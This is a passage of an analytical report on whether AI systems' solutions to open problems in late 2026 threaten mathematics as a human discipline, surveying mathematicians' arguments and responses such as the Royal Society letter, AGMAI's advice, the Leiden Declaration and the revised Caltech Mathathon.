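Bessis worries mainly about credit, whereas Collas worries about speed. AI shortens the time from problem to proof but barely changes the time people need to absorb it, so mathematicians in a field can produce results faster while understanding less.

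Saunders's precedent is what happened in Thurston's first subject, foliations, which fill a space with layers like the pages of a closed book. As a graduate student in the early 1970s, Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about them. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another not to go into the subject because he was cleaning it out. People told him, as a compliment, that he "was killing the field". Thurston later wrote that plenty of interesting and approachable questions had remained. He blamed his own papers, which were hard to follow without his background, and the lack of theorems left for others to claim. He later concentrated on explaining the basic ideas, and held back some of the proofs he knew so that others could earn credit.

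The study of foliations is probably the closest precedent for what Duminil-Copin described. So many results came out that people left the field long before its questions ran out, so AI could drive people away from percolation without solving everything in it. The damage to foliations was not permanent, since David Gabai used them in the 1980s to settle well-known questions about knots. But students who avoided foliations in the 1970s could move to another area, which would help less if AI were working through all the areas at once.

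The second step of Collas's argument has a gap. He defines understanding as human understanding from the start, so no machine could supply it. He concedes that he knows of nothing that prevents a machine from proposing its own definitions, but says somebody must still recognise the good ones. This shows that mathematics in his sense needs people, but not that anyone else will want mathematics in that sense.

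### Kasirzadeh's open-ended mathematics

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University and the DeepMind Institute, is more hopeful. In her October essay *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), she first separates four questions: what mathematical progress is, how AI disrupts the role of working mathematicians, how to educate future ones, and how to reorganise rewards. Most of the distress among mathematicians concerns the last three, but whether mathematics itself is in danger depends mainly on the first.

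She then distinguishes two models of progress. In the checklist model, progress means proving the items on a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. In the generative encounter model, mathematics is never finished, and its direction depends partly on what people want from it.

A machine could complete a checklist, but under the second model mathematics can't be completed, because answers change what people want to ask next. For example, after Alpöge's counterexample showed that a map satisfying the Jacobian condition could send three points to the same point, mathematicians wanted to know how many points such a map could merge. While the conjecture still seemed likely to be true, they could have asked that only as a way of looking for a counterexample.

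Kasirzadeh's distinction is a good argument against the idea that AI could finish mathematics. It gives less reason to think that human mathematicians will keep their role, since a machine might also choose the next question, and she says herself that human purposes shape mathematics only "for the time being".

Mark Braverman of Princeton University replies to this worry in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog. He urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics rather than ask what will happen to it, as if they were spectators. A machine may become better at predicting which questions will be fruitful, but that would not make it an authority on what people care about, just as a chef who knows which dishes go together can't tell her guests what they feel like eating. Mathematicians can only decide for themselves, though,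 and companies and governments may want something else.

### If AI can also explain

Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student in mathematics, made the strongest objection in July. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026), he supposes that AI becomes better than people at proving theorems and building theories, and also presents the results clearly and elegantly. Mathematicians console themselves that they could still appraise, teach and enjoy the results, but Hampshire doubts that anyone would pay them to.

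Many of the explanations were terrible, at least in October. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague had tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin", according to a passage that theHigherGeometer quoted on Mastodon.

Aaronson gave a fuller account of one such paper, a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many problems. One is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. One known fast method always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards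 a proof for as long as he had known her.

She read the machine's proof on the night of the release and found it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. GPT-6 Astra began to repair the explanation that same evening. When she asked it to state two key properties of one of the proof's main components, it gave reasonable versions by combining claims from all over the paper.

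Moshkovitz also said that the proof introduces a completely new code. Codes are ways of representing information, and they are central to proofs of this kind. This one was unlike the codes she knew, and she called it "alien craziness", though she thought there was a lot to learn from it. In August Collas had written that no system yet chose definitions and decided which objects deserved names. The new code may not meet his standard, since other people still have to find it useful, and Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof exists. But it is no longer safe to assume that only people will invent new concepts.

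Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, and his reason is mainly practical. He has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas behind all 372 results, they could use those ideas to do new things, some of them useful. But he acknowledges that people may be happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. If AI can do that as well as people can, his practical reason no longer applies.

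The remaining argument is that people want to understand things for themselves, and Bessis is content to rely on it. He expects machines to eventually overtake people in every part of mathematics, including canonization, but points out that people still go to the gym although robots are stronger. The desire to understand is a good reason to keep learning mathematics, but a weaker reason to employ thousands of research mathematicians. Most people at a gym are not trying to break records, and somebody who wants to understand numbers can spend a lifetime on results that are already in textbooks.

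Aaronson rejects another defence, that companies should leave open problems alone because solving them spoils mathematicians' fun. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work to be done. Aaronson imagined Hardy saying that to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him formulas by post. He argues that anyone is entitled to solve mathematical problems, and that a rule against solving them with AI would be unenforceable and would serve mathematicians' careers more than the public. If he is right, the discipline is not threatened merely because somebody else finds the answers first.

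### Why Go is a poor comparison

Bessis wrote his April essay after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called mathematics a closed system with rules, like Go and chess. The comparison can sound reassuring, because professionals still play Go for prize money even though DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

But Go is a contest between people, as djbinder points out, so professionals can keep playing new games against each other however strong the machines become. Competitions such as the Mathematical Olympiad can continue in much the same way, because their problems only need to be new to the contestants. If the aim of research is to be first, though, mathematicians lose that chance once a machine proves a theorem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

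The same permanence benefits the discipline. The result of a Go game matters mostly to the players and their fans, but anyone can use a theorem. djbinder mentions invariant theory, which nearly died out after David Hilbert solved its main problem. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the variables change in a certain way. For example, b² − 4ac is an invariant of the polynomial ax² + bx + c. It equals 25 − 24 = 1 for x² + 5x + 6. Replacing x by x + 1 gives x² + 7x + 12, for which it is still 49 − 48 = 1. Nineteenth-century mathematicians laboriously calculated lists of invariants for more complicated polynomials. In 1888 Hilbert proved, without writing the lists down, that a finite list always generates all the rest.

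Hilbert's proof ended much of the old invariant theory, but its ideas became foundations of modern algebra, and David Mumford revived the subject in the 1960s. So a discipline can gain from a result that closes one of its areas, provided that people take up the ideas in the proof, and Hilbert's colleagues could read his. Saunders would have a stronger case if he showed that machine proofs were closing areas without leaving ideas that people could use elsewhere. The unit distance proof clearly did leave some, but it is too early to tell for most of the October papers.

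### Learning without the struggle

Even excellent explanations might not be enough if people learn mathematics mainly by getting stuck. In *Slow Maths*, Isabelle Gallagher (2026), head of the French Mathematical Society, says that mathematicians at first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or improve a calculation. Later they could ask it to do the calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do. She calls this doping. Each step saves time, but in the last one mathematicians hand over the judgement that Collas thinks only practice can maintain.

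There are signs of this in teaching. Bessis quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who says that students now do incredibly well on homework and far worse on exams. This is one teacher's impression, but it is what one would expect if students hand in correct answers without doing the work that homework is meant to require.

Collas himself makes much of the case against this worry. Other people discovered almost everything a mathematician understands, but her understanding is still her own. Students still benefit from struggling with Pythagoras' theorem, although people have known proofs of it for more than two thousand years. Collas also thinks AI can train intuition, because a doctoral student can now find out in an afternoon, rather than in months, that she asked the wrong question.

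People will struggle with a problem that has already been solved if they have a reason not to look up the answer. Exams give students a reason. Researchers used to have to struggle because nobody knew the answer, and it is unclear what would replace that. It is too early to measure the effect on researchers, because nobody has yet gone through a whole doctorate with models as strong as those of late 2026.

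### Who would pay for understanding

Hampshire's point about money applies even if Thurston was right about everything else, because a funder can agree that the product of mathematics is understanding and still decline to pay for it.

States began to pay for pure research only from the seventeenth century onwards, according to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), and before then mathematicians found other ways to support themselves. Archimedes worked as a military engineer and Pierre de Fermat in the law. A community of peers lasted throughout, though its idea of what deserved praise changed. But Fermat could reach the frontier of mathematics in his spare time, while today it takes most people years of full-time training. A discipline of amateurs could probably keep classical mathematics alive but would struggle to do the same for the number theory behind the Riemann proof.

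Collas has a more practical argument. In 2001 the economists Ammon Salter and Ben Martin reviewed the evidence on publicly funded basic research and found six kinds of benefit. Published knowledge is only one of them. The others include trained people, new methods and the ability to solve problems. A government that took its theorems from AI and stopped funding mathematicians would therefore keep the cheapest benefit, published knowledge, and lose much of the rest.

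This is a good argument for now, but it relies on evidence from a time when machines did not compete with trained people. If AI can also do the mathematical work of graduates in banks and engineering firms, training them may be less valuable too.

Bessis would let funders buy results when people need the results themselves. He thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century. He wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. This view gives applied mathematicians a reason to use AI on a huge scale, but leaves pure mathematics dependent on funders who value understanding for its own sake.

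### Which version of Saunders's claim survives

If mathematics is a body of theorems, Saunders is wrong, because AI has added to it. His claim is plausible only if mathematics is human understanding, as Thurston held, or something close to it.

One version of Saunders's argument holds up well against Bessis. AI can wreck the system of credit and, as the sphere-packing episode showed, take away people's reasons for making results usable. Saunders can answer Collas that proofs may arrive faster than people absorb them, though Collas argues that this depends on what institutions choose to fund. Kasirzadeh's reply refutes the idea that mathematics could run out, but does not rule out that people will stop choosing its direction.

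The objection that AI may explain everything helps Saunders less than it seems to. If machines become superb teachers, understanding will be easier to get than ever. The main loss will be to people who made a living by providing it, which is again a threat to the profession rather than to the whole field.

The discipline would be in real danger if people stopped wanting the explanations. Thurston thought that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding. Such a community could shrink a great deal and still recover, as the study of foliations did, if some people still knew the subject and cared about it. Losing those people would probably take a generation or more of students choosing something else. "Dismantle" would then be a fair word for what had happened, but AI's solutions to open problems would be only part of the cause.

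## How mathematicians' institutions have responded

Universities, journals and learned societies strongly influence whether people go on studying mathematics, because they decide whom to train and what to reward. Since June 2026 mathematicians have used these institutions to start a few new projects and to publish letters, rules and recommendations, which no AI company has to follow. Most of the responses that changed something came from people who controlled what they wanted to change.

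### The Royal Society letter and meeting

On 16 September, eight days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They wanted the Society, Britain's science academy, to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins with "extreme concern" about what that pace means for "humanity and civilisation".

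*Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) is about a much larger worry than Saunders's. AI executives had been warning of a 10% chance that the technology would lead to human extinction within a decade, and the signers used mathematics mainly as evidence of how fast the models were improving. Green wrote that mathematicians should speak up because people often dismiss such warnings as company hype, while mathematicians could see this progress for themselves. The signers said that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry.

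Green's argument works well for the speed of AI progress but less well for the risk of extinction. People may or may not be able to control a model that can prove theorems about fluids, and number theorists know no more about that than other scientists do.

Almost 200 researchers had signed within a day, and Luckhurst put the later endorsements at about 500. The Society's meeting followed on 29 October. Luckhurst doubted that the signers had had a conference in mind. His criticism is fair, but Green himself convened the meeting with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating, so the Society was not simply putting him off. The tone had softened, however, and the subject had narrowed from civilisation to mathematics. The two conveners wanted a "constructive path", and Green's opening remark about a possible golden age, with much under threat, was milder than a call for an emergency.

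Speakers discussed how to use AI for discovery and for checking proofs, why human understanding still matters, and what should happen to publishing, recognition and people early in their careers. The Society published a summary on 16 November. According to *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10, the Society said the summary reflected "the range of views expressed". The proposals in it are therefore participants' suggestions and commit nobody. Richard DeMillo, the computer scientist who writes the blog, still took the meeting as a sign that institutions now see the danger to the way mathematicians examine one another's work.

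Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry made more definite proposals when they met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments reward more kinds of scholarly work, and that universities and funders give priority to students and early-career mathematicians. It also recommends that subject experts guide the building of reusable formal libraries. The Mathlib volunteers had wanted the same when Math Inc finished the sphere-packing proof ahead of them.

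The Harvard group said departments could adopt some of its hiring suggestions immediately, though they might temporarily mean more work for faculty. A department can change how it hires without OpenAI's permission, but it needs other departments to do the same, because a postdoc who spends three years on a beautiful explanation will probably have to apply for her next job elsewhere.

In Britain, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences set out priorities that include skills, independent verification and access to AI. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes the Academy's view that human expertise will remain essential for finding promising questions and supplying key ideas. This is a bold forecast, given that in the same month OpenAI released a model's proof of the unique games conjecture, which included new code.

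### A call to stop working with OpenAI

The angriest response came the day after the October release, in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). In the statement's best-known sentence, the group wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced mathematics, called the posting of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

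The Association based its case partly on advice that OpenAI had already received. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reported that 25 Fields medallists had published a statement in mid-September about what they called a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September. OpenAI's reaction led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

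Another member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, defended the group's independence. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and that no company takes part in their conversations. He acknowledged that the companies could ignore the group.

AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, after a survey that drew more than 600 replies. The advice begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The Association accused OpenAI of ignoring this request, with some justification. But the group also wrote that a company with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. OpenAI had more than 100 results by then, and Aaronson described the October release as following the group's recommendation.

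OpenAI did part of what the group asked:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models closed to other scientists | Results from an unreleased model |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Both for ten results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted, with no breakdown by difficulty |
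| Explain how staff chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |
| Write papers in a conventional, readable style | At least one that a specialist could not read without AI help |

The request to stop had no visible effect on OpenAI or Anthropic. One of OpenAI's papers is dated 5 October, and an internal Claude model found Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT on 16 October.

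The advisers tried again later that month. theHigherGeometer quoted their demand that OpenAI immediately release a result it had been holding back until its Lean proof was complete. OpenAI said the proof was finished, so the advisers saw no scientific reason to wait. OpenAI had asked a few scientists to lead the work on the result, and the advisers wanted everyone to have the same access. As with the unit distance proof, early access would give a few people a head start on follow-up work.

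Aaronson replied on his blog that the Association's members "speak for themselves, not for the math community as a whole". He is right that they can't claim to represent everybody. But AGMAI had asked for the same thing a week earlier on the central question of whether companies should be running these tests at all. The view is therefore not a fringe one, even if people who answer surveys about AI tend to feel strongly about it.

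Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better, slow down and prevent a catastrophe, rather than to leave open problems alone.

Even people who dislike the companies' conduct disagree about whether to advise them. The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, pointed out that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared. He thought mathematicians should spend their energy organising themselves. Hairer's view is that people who refuse to explain how to publish properly cannot then complain when the companies publish badly. He also thought refusing would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch Luddites.

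The Association's boycott is the only one of these measures that would hurt OpenAI. The effect depends on how much the company still needs outside mathematicians. It didn't need them to find the October proofs, which mostly came from single prompts, but it may need them more to make sense of the proofs, and a boycott would also delay that work.

### The Leiden Declaration

The most detailed rules predate all of this. They are in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June by Alper, Barany and colleagues, a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and scholars of science. The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, after which a working group of 16 spent eight months on the text. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported that more than 150 professors backed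 it at its launch. It has since gathered 4,445 signatures, and the International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and the Mathlib Initiative have endorsed it. According to HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI*, Tao is among its backers.

Its main rules for anyone who uses AI in a paper are:

1. Disclose the automated tools, in a section of the paper set aside for tools and computing.
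2. Make an effort to find and credit the work that made the result possible, and say so if that can't be done properly.
3. Take full responsibility for the arguments and the citations, whatever produced them.
4. Give credit to people, and never to an automated system.

The authors also ask learned societies to insist on peer review, and governments to pay for public computing and consult experts before believing press releases. The University of Edinburgh, where one of them works, has pointed out that they do not want to ban AI. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) says he helped write the document because he thinks the industry's publicity distorts the purpose of mathematics, which is mainly to expand human understanding.

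These rules address the damage to credit and the burden on referees. Journals can enforce them by rejecting papers that have no disclosure section, so the rules could bind most academics, but a company that posts results on its own website doesn't need a journal. OpenAI put only its own name on the Navier–Stokes paper, and Anthropic's paper on invariant subspaces is signed by Claude, which breaks the fourth rule. Alper and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. They wrote that mathematicians have a recognised role in public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions, so they could only ask that joint projects with industry meet the usual standards.

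The third rule is also harder to follow than it was in June. Alpöge can vouch that the Riemann proof is correct because Lean accepted it, but he doesn't understand large parts of the argument, so he can't vouch for it as an author normally would. Under the fourth rule, he still gets all the credit. Disclosure makes this less misleading if hiring committees read it.

The critic profbachman raised almost exactly this case in *The Leiden Declaration*, imagining that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 10 billion lines long. profbachman complained that the declaration never considered whether mathematicians should reject a checked proof that nobody can read. The declaration did suggest that societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments, which comes close to what the Clay Institute now wants before it pays, but it offered no guidance on what to do with such a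 theorem in the meantime. profbachman also found it odd that the declaration listed AI's dangers to society and left out its broader benefits.

Some of the text has aged badly. The authors described the technology as of May 2026, and their advice, "Don't believe the hype", proved poor when a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came at the end of that summer. Other parts look better now than they did then. For instance, the authors warned about formal statements that don't match the intended theorem, and Kevin Buzzard later found such gaps in some of OpenAI's Lean code.

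A week after the Riemann proof appeared, Brune and van Erven (2026) still upheld the principle behind the rules in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands. They insisted that people must remain responsible for understanding a result and for its correctness.

### Five million pounds for Imperial College

Buzzard is also getting money to try a different way of working. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) announced on 27 October that he would lead the Langlands Lab, funded by the algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets. The lab will study the Langlands programme, a large set of proved and conjectured links between number theory and other fields, especially analysis.

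A small example shows what such a link looks like. Take the equation y² + y = x³ − x², and count its solutions among the remainders after division by a prime p. For the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 there are 4, 4, 4 and 9 solutions. Subtracting each count from its prime gives −2, −1, 1 and −2. Now multiply out this infinite product:

```
q × (1 − q)² (1 − q²)² (1 − q³)² …
  × (1 − q¹¹)² (1 − q²²)² (1 − q³³)² …
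= q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ …
```

The same four numbers appear in front of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷, and the pattern continues for every prime, though the equation has no visible connection to the product. A machine could check a proof of the match in Lean, but most mathematicians would want to know why the two are related.

The lab aims to produce new results verified in Lean, papers that make those results accessible to other mathematicians, and free interactive tools for exploring difficult proofs. The Riemann proof was verified in Lean but came without such a paper or tools.

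Imperial also wants the lab to explore how AI could transform doctoral training, which matters for students whose thesis questions a chatbot can answer in an afternoon. A student there might learn to judge whether a formal statement correctly expresses the intended mathematics, and to rewrite a machine's proof so that people can follow it. To award her a doctorate for this, examiners would have to accept an explanation as original work. Her prospects also depend on whether Claude can do all the explaining itself by the time she finishes.

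The lab places no obligations on any company, and it is small by the companies' standards. Its £5 million is about $6.5 million (at $1.30 to the pound), roughly what the tokens OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost at public prices. The Leiden authors would probably also have reservations, because they asked for public laboratories that are financially independent of industry. XTX doesn't sell mathematical AI, so it has less reason than OpenAI to want impressive headlines. But the lab will probably rely on models from companies that do sell it, since no university has a model as strong.

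### How the Caltech Mathathon changed

XTX also helped to rescue a student competition. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, it began in August, when Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old at the California Institute of Technology, suggested that he and his friends lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. Almost as a joke, they asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full $1 million, and OpenAI matched it. The students then announced a "Caltech Mathathon", in which 100 teams would compete to settle conjectures and build new theories.

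Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, wrote an open letter asking them to suspend it, and about 2,000 mathematicians signed. They feared a flood of bad papers and thought the AI companies would take credit for talented undergraduates' work. About the same number of people applied to take part or to judge.

Tao and Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech, got the students and their critics talking. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that teams look for new proofs of old results. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, told Quanta Magazine they had realised that mathematics could advance without anyone settling an open question. During the negotiations, OpenAI abruptly dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the students agreed to part ways. XTX and a nonprofit that Tao leads, the Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, took over the funding and logistics.

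The two sides announced the new format together on 28 September. Teams would get a public list of problems and work on them for 40 hours in mid-November. Some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors, which should take them into January 2027.

Zhao has been collecting long, difficult proofs for the list. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof that every finite group with an odd number of members can be built up from the simplest kind of group, whose members are all powers of a single one. It is more than 250 pages long and fills the whole autumn 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. The theorem has been certain for decades, but if a team found a proof half as long, students might finally be able to read it.

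The new format meets most of the letter's objections. Mentors and two months of revision should keep out the worst papers, and a company is less likely to take the credit without the original sponsors. The format also doesn't reduce the supply of open problems. AI can shorten proofs, as it did with the Riemann proof in November, but a student who has spent two months working on an argument with a mentor will have learned something whether or not AI shortens it.

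The agreement succeeded because a few dozen people who could change the event met to discuss it, and it applied only to them. Over Thanksgiving weekend, less than two weeks after the revised Mathathon's scheduled date, volunteers with their own AI subscriptions did roughly what the students had first planned.
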